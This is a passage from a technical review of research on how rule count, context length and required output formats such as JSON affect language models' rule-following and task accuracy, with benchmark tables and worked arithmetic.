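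The experiment also gives a rough measure of task success, which is how often the model lost its place in the text by skipping lines, merging them or stopping early. This happened in 995 requests, or about a third. It was much more likely when the text was longer or a larger share of its words had to be replaced. For a given length and share, the number of rules made no difference. More rules made the model more likely to break a rule, but no more likely to fail at copying the text. Copying requires little reasoning, though, and more rules might have hurt performance on a harder task.

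### Benchmarks for agents

None of these tests involves an agent working on a project. AgentIF (2025) comes closer, with 707 instructions from real agent applications, each with about 12 constraints on average. The best model in the original tests fully satisfied fewer than 30% of the instructions. Even a model that met each constraint 90% of the time, with independent lapses, would fully satisfy only about 29% of the instructions. AgentIF scores only whether models meet the constraints, so it can't show whether those that broke more of them also did the task worse.

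*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 217 tasks in working software projects. Each task has an average of 33 checks, from sources such as the system prompt, the rule file and the user's request. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, passing 85.6% of the checks on average and every check in 28.1% of runs. The other seven models passed about 80% to 84% of the checks on average, and every check in 10% to 18% of runs.

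Here the independence baseline is wrong in the opposite direction, because it predicts too few perfect runs. If Claude passed each check 85.6% of the time and its failures were independent, it would pass all 33 checks less than 1% of the time. It did so more often, so its failures must have clustered in certain tasks or runs, or on certain checks. An organisation that sees this pattern would learn more from finding out which tasks and rules cause the failures than from counting its rules.

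The all-checks figure may be too low because some checks are faulty. Ding and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to write the checks, and people who reviewed a sample found slightly under 5% of them ambiguous or otherwise faulty. At that rate, a task with 33 checks would have one or two bad ones, and a single bad check can make a perfect run count as a failure.

Some failures were also easy to correct. Ding and colleagues took tasks that agents had partly failed, listed the failed checks in the request and ran the agents again. The share of runs that passed every check rose from 38.4% to 45.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 21.4% to 38.2% for GLM-4.6. The agents did better with more instructions in the prompt because the new text repeated what they had missed. Part of the gain could come from the second attempt itself, since the experiment had no group that tried again without the list.

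Ding and colleagues' benchmark combines task success and rule-following in its scores, although they describe it as separating the two. About 79% of the checks test compliance with formats, styles and policies, and most of the rest test the work itself, such as whether the agent implemented the required code. An agent that fixes the bug but breaks a naming rule fails the all-checks measure, as does one that follows every rule but leaves the bug in place.

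*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores rule-following and task performance separately. An agent builds a small software project over about seven rounds of requests. Each round has an average of 13 constraints, some from a rule file and others from the user. After the last round, a judge agent tests the finished program against about 16 functional requirements. The table covers the six models for which the paper reports both kinds of score, all run in Claude Code.

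| Model | Constraints met | Rounds with all constraints met | Functions that work | Projects with all functions working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 8.7% | 90.2% | 37.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.5% | 8.9% | 83.0% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.7% | 6.4% | 79.2% | 26.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 73.2% | 7.8% | 75.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0% | 11.1% | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 68.8% | 2.0% | 66.5% | 9.0% |

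Wen and colleagues report a strong correlation between meeting more constraints and building more working functions. A generally stronger model would do better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that breaking rules causes worse code. The share of rounds in which a model followed every rule would be a particularly bad guide to software quality. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share in the table but tied for the fewest working functions.

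GLM-5.2, a newer model whose functional scores weren't reported, did best on the constraints. It met 80.4% of them overall, but met all of them in only 12.7% of rounds. So even with recent models, an agent rarely meets all of a dozen detailed constraints. Compliance also fell in later rounds, but the number of constraints isn't the only thing that changes as a conversation gets longer.

Agents followed some kinds of constraints much better than others. They almost always used the right file encoding and put files in the right place. They did much worse with exact quantities, such as the length of comments, and with constraints that required them to coordinate several steps. They also had more trouble when a constraint replaced an earlier one than when it was new, perhaps because the old version was still in the conversation.

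The main results don't include runs of the same projects without the constraints, so we can't tell from them whether the constraints reduced functionality. The closest comparison for coding agents is still the one by Dang and colleagues, in which a file of policies raised compliance but hardly changed the number of bugs fixed.

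## Is it the number of rules or the length of the text?

Adding rules also makes a prompt longer, so some of the harm that people attribute to the number of rules could come from the added length. In that case, shortening every rule would help as much as deleting some of them. Shortening them would do little if the harm comes from their number.

### How extra text can dilute attention

As Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind explained in 2025, according to The Decoder, a model has to divide its attention across the whole input. How much weight the relevant token loses to extra text depends on how far its score is above the rest. If it leads `n` other tokens by `g`, and those others all have the same score, its weight is

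`w = exp(g) / (exp(g) + n)`

| Lead of the relevant token | Weight among 100 others | Weight among 10,000 others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.7% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 68.8% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

With a lead of 5, the relevant token gets almost no weight in the longer text. But a model can make up for a hundredfold increase in text by raising the lead by only 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. Models can learn to do this in training, which is one reason trained models partly avoid dilution. They also compute many sets of weights, and a single set that picks out the right token can pass that token's content on to later steps.

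This only partly solves the problem, because the model still has to tell relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. Suppose the relevant token again has a lead of 10 over most other tokens, but nine tokens score as high as it does. Each of the ten then gets at most 10% of the weight, even if the prompt contains almost nothing else. By this arithmetic, a few similar rules could take more weight away from a rule than pages of unrelated text would.

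### Tests of long inputs up to 2024

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi et al., 2023) found that models solved fewer school maths problems when short pieces of irrelevant information were added. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024) tested models on questions about a set of documents and varied the position of the document that held the answer. According to Kutomanov's review, accuracy was highest when that document came first or last and noticeably lower when it was in the middle, even for models built for long inputs.

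At the time, developers commonly tested long inputs with a "needle in a haystack", a single sentence hidden in a long text that the model must find. RULER (Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) added harder tasks in which the model had to find several needles, follow a chain of references, or combine information from the whole text. Almost all of the 17 models tested found a single needle every time, but their scores on the harder tasks fell sharply as the text grew. Their developers said all 17 could handle at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half did so satisfactorily.

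### NoLiMa and Context Rot

In a standard needle test, a model has to find a fact (the "needle") in a long text. The question and the needle share words, so the model can succeed by matching them. NoLiMa (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) removed the overlap. One needle says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question asks which character has been to Helsinki, where the museum is. All 13 models tested were advertised as supporting at least 128,000 tokens, and they did well on inputs of under 1,000. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half their short-input accuracy. GPT-4o, one of the other two, dropped from 99.3% to 69.7%.

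About 72% of NoLiMa's questions also require outside knowledge, such as where a museum is. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tried to separate the difficulty of the question from the effect of length by keeping each question and needle the same and changing only the amount of surrounding text. Chroma, which makes retrieval software for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the needle resembled the question less.

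The kind of text also affected accuracy. Chroma asked about the best writing advice from a college classmate and added distractors to the text, such as the best advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, and the effect was larger in longer texts. Rules in a rule file often resemble each other in this way, so they may be closer to distractors than to neutral padding. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text into random order, but Chroma has no explanation for this.

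Chroma also asked 306 questions about chat histories, giving each model either the full history of about 113,000 tokens or just the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. With the full version, the model also has to find the relevant parts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. In some of their errors, the Claude models declined to guess. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give two dates that were in it.

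### Length without distraction

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer text lowers a model's performance even when the model can retrieve everything it needs. They split each short task into its evidence and its question, put padding between the two, and checked separately whether the model could recite both word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as padding, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than without padding.

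The essays might still have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell, but by less. Finally, they masked the padding so the model could not attend to it. The model could then use only the evidence and the question, and only the distance between them had changed.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B: no padding → 3,750 → 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral-7B: no padding → 3,750 → 30,000 masked tokens |
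|---|---|---|
| Adding three given numbers | 97.0% → 86.0% → 47.0% | 66.0% → 61.0% → 32.0% |
| School maths | 86.1% → 84.4% → 66.5% | 64.5% → 62.4% → 49.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% → 51.5% → 41.7% | 53.8% → 49.1% → 42.0% |
| Short programs | 57.3% → 51.8% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 27.5% → 26.9% |

Dilution can't explain these losses, because masked tokens take no attention weight from the others. Du and colleagues suggest that models learn a bias about position and use information less well at distances that were rare in training. A large empty gap is an unusual input, however, and may exaggerate the problem. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral when the blank spaces came first and the evidence stood directly before the question, so the loss didn't depend on the gap alone.

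Larger models were much less sensitive to padding. With blank spaces as padding, GPT-4o lost 7 to 8.5 points on school maths, but the loss was the same at 7,500 tokens as at 30,000. The model still added the three numbers correctly every time. Gemini 2.0 scored 6 to 9 points higher on the maths problems with padding than without.

### How a rule file compares

Most of these tests used far more text than a rule file contains.

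| Text | Approximate length in tokens |
|---|---|
| Fifty rules of 12 words each | 800 |
| Shortest padding in the masking test | 3,750 |
| Inputs on which most models in NoLiMa lost over half their accuracy | 32,000 |
| Full chat histories in *Context Rot* | 113,000 |

A file of fifty short rules has about 600 words, similar to the inputs NoLiMa used as its easy baseline, so these studies alone don't show that a system prompt of that length is long enough to hurt. Many real files are longer. The average CLAUDE.md has 287 lines, which would be almost 4,000 tokens at ten words a line. With padding of that length, the two models in the masking test lost 2 to 11 points, but both are old and have only 7 to 8 billion parameters. The newest models in any of these tests date from mid-2025, and today's leading models may well lose less. McMillan found no effect of file size on compliance with one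 rule in Claude Code sessions, which are closer to practice.

Better evidence suggests that number can do harm even when length stays the same. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Wang and Sun in which a model reads a stream of updates to named values and must report the latest value of each. With the input length fixed, Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two names but right less than 5% of the time with 46. Kutomanov's own replacement rules also interfered with each other after the analysis controlled for text length. Neither task is much like coding. Still, for a file of a few hundred words, the number of rules and their similarity are more plausible causes of harm than the length of the text.

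### Where a rule stands in the list

Developers might want to put important rules first or last if models use the middle of a long text badly, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Chroma placed the sentences that models had to find at 11 positions and found no notable difference, though finding one sentence is easier than the task Liu and colleagues set.

The best position for an instruction in a list depends on the model. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, described in Kutomanov's review, models had to write a text containing 3 to 20 required words, which were listed in many different orders. GPT-4 and Llama-2-13B included the early words more often, while Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B included the late ones more often. In IFScale, a test with up to 500 required words, models treated early and late words about equally in short lists. The bias towards early words was strongest in lists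 of 150 to 200, and errors were spread evenly again in the longest lists. A team with forty rules therefore has little to gain from moving one to the top. Zeng and colleagues did find, though, that several models did better when the hardest constraints came first, which is easy to try.

### Rules behind a long transcript

Length matters more once an agent has been working for a while. The rule file stays near the start of the prompt while file contents, test results and the agent's own messages pile up after it, so the rules get farther and farther from the next decision. If the transcript has reached 35,000 tokens, cutting the rule file from 800 tokens to 400 shortens the whole prompt by about 1%.

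Several benchmarks measure how compliance changes over a conversation, but the early ones added rules along the way. *Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended the IFEval prompts to three turns, adding one new constraint in each of the last two. All 14 models got worse, and OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 87.7% to 70.7%. Part of that fall comes from the scoring, because half of the score counts only outputs that satisfy every constraint so far. If a model kept each constraint 90% of the time, and started with 1.5 constraints on average, its score would drop from about 88% to 80% without any forgetting.

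Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, separated the two effects. They simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns, in which users with different jobs and interests asked everyday questions. They took constraints, such as "All responses must be snarky", from real chats. They tested ten open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The table shows how much the share of fully compliant replies fell from the first turn to the last.

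| Constraints | Average of all models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two more added later | 63% | 40% |

The first row is the clearest evidence that compliance decays with length, because the number of constraints never changes. Some of that decay may have occurred because the researchers dropped the oldest turns when a conversation outgrew a model's context window, which could have removed the constraint. The last row overstates the decay because models had one constraint to satisfy in the first turn and three in the last. But once all three were in force, models did worse than when they had received all three at the start. Models seem to follow rules less well when the rules are scattered through a conversation than when they are listed together.

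Canaverde and colleagues also left out constraints that models tend to satisfy without being told to. Real rule files contain many rules that an agent would follow anyway, and compliance with those rules should decline less.

Stronger models hold up better, at least over shorter conversations. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one lasting rule and then asked questions whose natural answers would break it. For example, a model told to answer in exactly three bullet points might be asked to explain the pros and cons of several approaches. On average, 90.9% of replies both followed the rule and answered the question at turn 3, and 90.0% did at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by far the weakest at 62.4% overall, fell by 10 points, while the other six models, taken together, didn't get worse.

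Zhu and Yuan tested whether a model had lost the rule by making a copy of each conversation and asking the model there to state it. The model could state the rule in 88.6% of the failures, so a larger context window or a better memory would not have prevented most of them.

### Whether repeating the rules helps

If distance from the rules causes the decay, repeating them near the end should reverse it. *MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested this in conversations about images that ran for up to 20 turns and accumulated up to six rules. Compliance fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. The researchers then repeated all the rules given so far at the end of each prompt.

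| Model | Compliance, rules only where first given | Compliance, rules also repeated at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.3% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 97.4% |

The repetition made the prompt longer without adding any rules, yet compliance rose by more than 20 points for every model. Some of the gain may come from gathering scattered rules into one list, which a rule file already does.

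Two other results suggest that models can follow a rule after a great deal of text if the rule is recent. In SEQUOR, when a new constraint replaced the old one, compliance returned to its first-turn level, even at turn 41. It then declined again, often faster than at the beginning. *LIFBENCH* (2024) always put the instruction at the end of a single prompt, after 4,000 to 128,000 tokens of lists or documents. Most of the 20 models it tested scored significantly lower overall as the input grew, particularly beyond 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, but they produced the required format almost as reliably. Scores fell most steeply for picking out the right parts of the input. A reminder may therefore restore compliance in a long session without restoring the quality of the work.

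Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that as the context grows, tool-using agents break prohibitions more often but keep following requirements. Gamage also found that restating the rules restores compliance. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a system that keeps standing rules explicit in every input. In its one worked example, the user wanted every reply to begin with the letter r. The model broke this rule at turn 4 both with and without the system, but by turn 10 it was following the rule again only with the system.

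Du and colleagues found that a similar step helps with the task itself. They had the model first recite the relevant evidence, then solve the problem from a new, short prompt containing only what it had recited. On school maths problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also rose from 70.6% to 76.2% with no padding, so not all of the gain came from shortening the input. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions from RULER. The method works only when the model can find everything it needs, which is harder in a large code project than in a maths problem.

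## Do stronger models still pay for constraints?

The models that lost the most accuracy in the tests so far were mostly small or old. To find out whether stronger models lose any, researchers often use output format as the constraint. Software that calls a language model usually needs the reply in a fixed format such as JSON, which stores information in named fields. A format should change how an answer looks but not whether it is right, so any fall in accuracy is easier to interpret than one caused by, say, a word limit. Researchers call this fall the format tax:

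`format tax = accuracy with free-form output − accuracy when a format is required`

### JSON replies in 2024

*Let Me Speak Freely* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with JSON and similar formats, and most later work on the subject responds to it. One test used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The prompt either asked for JSON in general or specified two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. The last column shows how many JSON replies on GSM8K a program couldn't read.

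| Model | Free text | JSON, any fields | JSON, specified fields | Unreadable JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.03% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |

For Claude and Llama, the drop in score with specified fields is about as large as the share of unreadable replies, so many of the "wrong" answers may have been right answers in broken JSON. Scores improved when the researchers had a model repair the broken replies. GPT-3.5 almost always wrote readable JSON, so its drop must have another cause. On a different task, joining the last letters of several words, every reply it gave in JSON mode (a setting meant to guarantee valid JSON) put the answer before the reasoning. The model therefore had to answer before working it out, a problem caused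 by the order of the fields rather than by JSON itself.

Formats sometimes helped with classification. Gemini, for example, did much better at choosing a medical diagnosis in JSON mode. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed the losses on behalf of .txt, which makes software for structured output. Kurt reran the tests, found that structured output improved results, and blamed the original losses on prompts that weren't comparable.

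### Asking for a format and enforcing it

A developer can simply ask for a format in the prompt, or can also enforce it with constrained decoding. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding sets the probability of each token that would break the format to zero and scales up the rest:

`new probability of an allowed token = old probability / Z`

`Z` is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose the next token completes the answer, and the model gives a probability of 60% to the right answer, 15% to a wrong but valid answer and 25% to invalid text. Then `Z` is 0.75, and the right answer's probability rises to 80%.

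In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the two steps separately. They tested ten models on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, requiring answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The changes below are in percentage points, averaged over tasks and formats.

| Model | Free-form accuracy | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
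|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

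Among the six top open models, most of the accuracy loss came from asking for the format. With the fullest prompt, asking for it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Describing the format in more detail or adding examples didn't eliminate the loss.

The last three models, which are newer and closed, performed no worse when asked for a format. All three are cheaper models, so strength alone probably doesn't explain this. Training may matter more. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes both training models to understand complicated formats and enforcing those formats, but Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether such training explains their results.

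Enforcing a format could still greatly reduce accuracy. With XML enforced, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on maths fell by 59.4 points because the model filled the answer field with placeholders like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." It scored 29.5% on the XML prompt, while the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% on the same prompt. Enforcing JSON caused no similar drop for GPT-5.4 nano, and Lee and colleagues suspect that its training with enforced formats covered little besides JSON.

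The open models also changed their answers far more often than these averages show. When asked for a format, they got about 24% of the questions they had answered correctly in free form wrong. Their free-form accuracy was 61.5%, so these errors alone would have lowered it by nearly 15 points. The net fall was only about 4 points, so roughly 10 points' worth of answers must have gone from wrong to right. Much of the movement may therefore be instability that any prompt change can cause, as in the SustainScore tests.

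Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, agree that enforcement is rarely the problem. They prove that if the reasoning is already fixed and the format permits the correct answer, constrained decoding can't make that answer less likely, because it divides the answer's probability by the product of the `Z` values along the way, each of which is at most 1. In their tests of open models with matched prompts, enforcement also equalled or improved accuracy. On the last-letter task, for example, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 86.8% to 89.9% when they enforced the form of the final answer after free reasoning. Some of that gain comes from better formatting, because their scoring counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error. The proof also doesn't apply when the format covers the reasoning itself, since the constraint may then block a good line of reasoning.

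Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that enforcing a format lowers performance and requesting one does not. Differences in software might explain the disagreement. Verma cites a study in which one model's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 points across five programs for running models, with the same prompts and settings. A team that enforces a format should therefore test it with the software it uses.

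### Hard maths in JSON

Lee and colleagues found no performance loss in the newer closed models, but Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the tests were too easy for them. Fan used 100 problems from the hardest level of a competition maths set. The JSON prompt required fields for the known values, the approach, every step with a check, and the final answer. On GSM8K, the same prompt changed accuracy by at most 4 points for any model.

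The apparent harm from JSON on the hard problems might have come from the prompt's length and the amount of analysis it asked for. Fan therefore added a control prompt of similar length that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose.

| Model | Short prompt, free text | Detailed prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
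| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku lost 8.0 points when asked for more analysis and another 28.2 when it had to write that analysis in JSON. Sonnet lost almost nothing either way.

Much of Haiku's loss, however, came from the 2,048-token limit on its replies. Haiku reached the limit in 49% of its JSON replies, and nearly all of those were wrong. The effect of such a limit can be large. When Verma raised Qwen3-8B's limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens, with everything else the same, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 51.6% to 93.2%. Fan reran Haiku with higher limits.

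| Condition | Accuracy | Replies cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, limit of 2,048 | 88.7% | 0% |
| JSON, limit of 2,048 | 52.5% | 49% |
| JSON, limit of 4,096 | 81.7% | 9% |
| JSON, limit of 8,192 | 84.0% | 2% |

With enough room to finish its replies, Haiku lost 4.7 points instead of 36.2, and its accuracy was higher in JSON than in the prose control. So there is little evidence that JSON itself made Haiku reason worse. GPT-4o mini is a better example of a real loss, because none of its replies were cut off and a higher length limit barely helped, but it is a small model from 2024.

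Sonnet's result is also less certain than it looks in the first table. When Fan later reran the long JSON prompt in a related experiment, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, compared with 93% the first time. Its scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the company was serving the model. That is possible, but the only result that failed to repeat is the one in which the constraints did not lower a strong model's score.

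The effect depended on how much structure was required. Haiku and GPT-4o mini did about as well with a single field for reasoning before the answer as they did in free text. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 58.3% to 47.1% when it had to list its steps in separate fields, and to 36.3% with the full set of fields.

### Opus 4.7 on competition problems

Fan also tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition for American high-school students. Opus solved 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. On 198 graduate-level science questions, it scored 4.0 points lower in JSON, which could also be chance. Combined, the two results are statistically significant (p = 0.024), but Fan decided to combine them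 after seeing the data.

When Opus could reason at length before answering, it solved 94.7% of the AIME problems in JSON, and the gap between free text and JSON shrank to 2.3 points. A strong model may still lose some accuracy, but this evidence is weak, and the loss is far smaller than GPT-4o mini's 28 points.

### The headroom hypothesis

Fan hypothesizes that formatting and reasoning compete for the same limited capacity. A model has capacity to spare for the format when a task is well below the limit of what it can do, but not when the task is near that limit. If so, formatting should cause almost no loss in performance on easy tasks, the largest loss on tasks near the limit, and no loss on tasks the model would fail anyway.

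A simpler account predicts much the same pattern. Suppose a constraint always halves the odds of success, however hard the task is.

| Accuracy without the constraint | Accuracy with the odds halved | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 96.1% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 |

If a constraint lowers the odds of success by the same factor on every task, the success rate falls most on tasks of middling difficulty. A larger loss on harder tasks therefore doesn't by itself show that a model ran out of capacity. Fan's main statistical analysis uses odds and still finds that JSON hurts weaker models more (p = 0.004). But it covers only four models, and replies from one of them, Haiku, were often cut off.

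Some of Fan's results also fit the hypothesis badly. Sonnet and Haiku were equally accurate in free text, so accuracy couldn't have predicted which would suffer. Fan suggests measuring headroom by length instead, since Sonnet needed a median of 94 tokens on problems where Haiku needed 665. Opus solved 96.2% of the AIME problems, which should have left it plenty of headroom, yet it seemed to lose 5 points. On 500 much harder maths problems, it solved 28.8% and lost nothing. Fan calls this a floor effect, but Opus still had plenty of accuracy to lose.

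The strongest null results come from Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who report in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* that format had no effect on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons (eight tasks in three formats), each judged at two significance levels. At the usual 5% level, two comparisons showed an effect, and chance alone would produce about one. Of those two effects, one was a small loss (99.2% to 96.5% on tracking shuffled objects in JSON) and the other was a gain.

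That fits the headroom hypothesis on the several tasks where GPT-4o already scored about 95%. It fits less well on the tasks that were hard for GPT-4o, though the test there wasn't very sensitive. On questions about running computer systems, even an increase in accuracy from 25% to 33% with JSON wasn't significant. Yuan and colleagues found more effects in smaller models (7 of 24 results), while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was consistently unaffected.

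For coding agents, the hypothesis predicts that a long rule file does no harm on routine fixes but lowers success on tasks the agent can barely do. It would also explain why Anthropic's coding scores didn't change when it cut most of Claude Code's system prompt, if those tests were easy for the model. But *Guardrails Beat Guidance* found no decline with up to 50 rules, even though it used bugs near the limit of what the agent could fix, where the hypothesis predicts the largest loss.

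Agents may avoid the problem because they can reason before they act. Their tool calls usually have a fixed format, and Fan tested what happens when a model can't write anything else. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the hard maths problems fell from 60% to 10% when it had to reply with only a tool call. When it could reason in one turn and submit the answer through the tool in the next, it scored 59%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which could write text alongside its tool call, also lost no accuracy.

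### Reasoning models under constraints

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, which might protect them in the same way. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu et al., 2025) tested 23 of these models on 420 maths problems, both without constraints and with one to three, such as a word limit, a ban on commas or a required closing phrase.

| Model | Correct without constraints | Correct with constraints |
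|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.0% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.1% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.5% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.6% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 71.2% | 54.0% |

A model's size is a poor guide to how much performance it loses under constraints. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models generally lost less, and the 32-billion-parameter model's loss is small enough to be chance. But the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost 17 points, more than even the smallest Qwen3 model. It was trained to reason by imitating another model's solutions, without the reinforcement learning that Qwen3-32B had, and most other models trained that way also lost a lot.

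Fu and colleagues compared four models' results by difficulty and found a larger relative loss in accuracy on the easy GSM8K problems than on AIME. The headroom hypothesis predicts the opposite, unless AIME was so hard for these models that they had little accuracy to lose.

Repeating the constraints can raise compliance, as it did in the conversations described earlier, but it can also make answers less accurate. When Fu and colleagues restated the constraints at the end of Qwen3-32B's reasoning, the share of replies that met all of them rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while the share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. They also inserted the word "Wait" to make the model continue, so the reminder may not account for the whole drop in accuracy. A team that adds reminders should check task success as well as compliance.

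Reasoning can also make a model worse at following constraints. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) told models to reason step by step before answering prompts from IFEval, the standard compliance test. Compliance fell in 13 of 14 models. Llama-3-8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from 90.6% to 90.2%. Reasoning helped with some requirements, such as producing valid JSON or using a rare letter six times. It hurt when models focused on the content and missed a simple limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke a rule. Li and colleagues measured only compliance, not whether the answers were right.

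### Solving first and formatting afterwards

If a format does harm by interfering with reasoning, a model should do better when it solves the problem before formatting the answer. Lee and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first, the model answered in free form, then reformatted its answer in a second call. In the second, it used a thinking mode to reason in a separate scratchpad before writing the formatted reply. They compared both with formatting in a single pass without thinking, over 72 combinations of model, task and format.

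| Method | Average change in accuracy | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second call for formatting | +6.8 points | 42 of 72 | 2 of 72 |
| Thinking before the formatted reply | +9.2 points | 43 of 72 | 11 of 72 |

Only part of these gains is recovered loss, because thinking usually helps on hard problems whatever the format. A fairer comparison is with free-form answers that also follow thinking. Compared with those, the single-pass formatted answers scored between 3 points lower and 8 points higher, depending on the model and task, so thinking removed most of the accuracy loss from formatting. The second call was sometimes more accurate than the original free-form answer, which suggests that it also corrected mistakes or made answers easier for the scoring program to find.

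Fan got similar results with a single prompt that told the model to reason freely first and then write the JSON.

| Model | Free text | JSON throughout | Reasoning first, then JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |

Haiku recovered about 80% of its loss and GPT-4o mini about 87%. Raising the token limit had worked about as well for Haiku. GPT-4o did better than it had in free text, perhaps because the prompt divided the work into clear steps.

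The method works because filling in the fields is mostly copying once the model has written its solution. If the model has to fill in the fields as it reasons, the format can lead it to skip steps. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of formatted answers were shorter than the free-form answers to the same questions, and that right answers were most likely to become wrong when the length changed a lot in either direction. Of the 35 Haiku failures Fan analyzed, 20 left out part of the reasoning.

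A scratchpad protects the reasoning partly because models hardly apply formatting rules there. In Lee and colleagues' tests, no more than about 3% of the sentences in the scratchpad mentioned the format. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gave six open reasoning models rules about the reasoning itself, such as writing it in JSON or without commas. The models followed these rules 15.6% of the time, compared with 57.3% when the same rules applied to the final answer. None ever wrote its reasoning in JSON when told to. This makes the reasoning hard to control, but it also leaves the model free to solve the problem in its own way.

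Formatting the answer in a second call roughly doubles the number of tokens, and it helps more with some tasks than others. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-5 nano for essays and other writing in LaTeX, a format for typeset documents, its quality score fell by 4.8 points without thinking and 7.9 with it. With a second call for the formatting, the score fell by 1.5 and 1.1 points.

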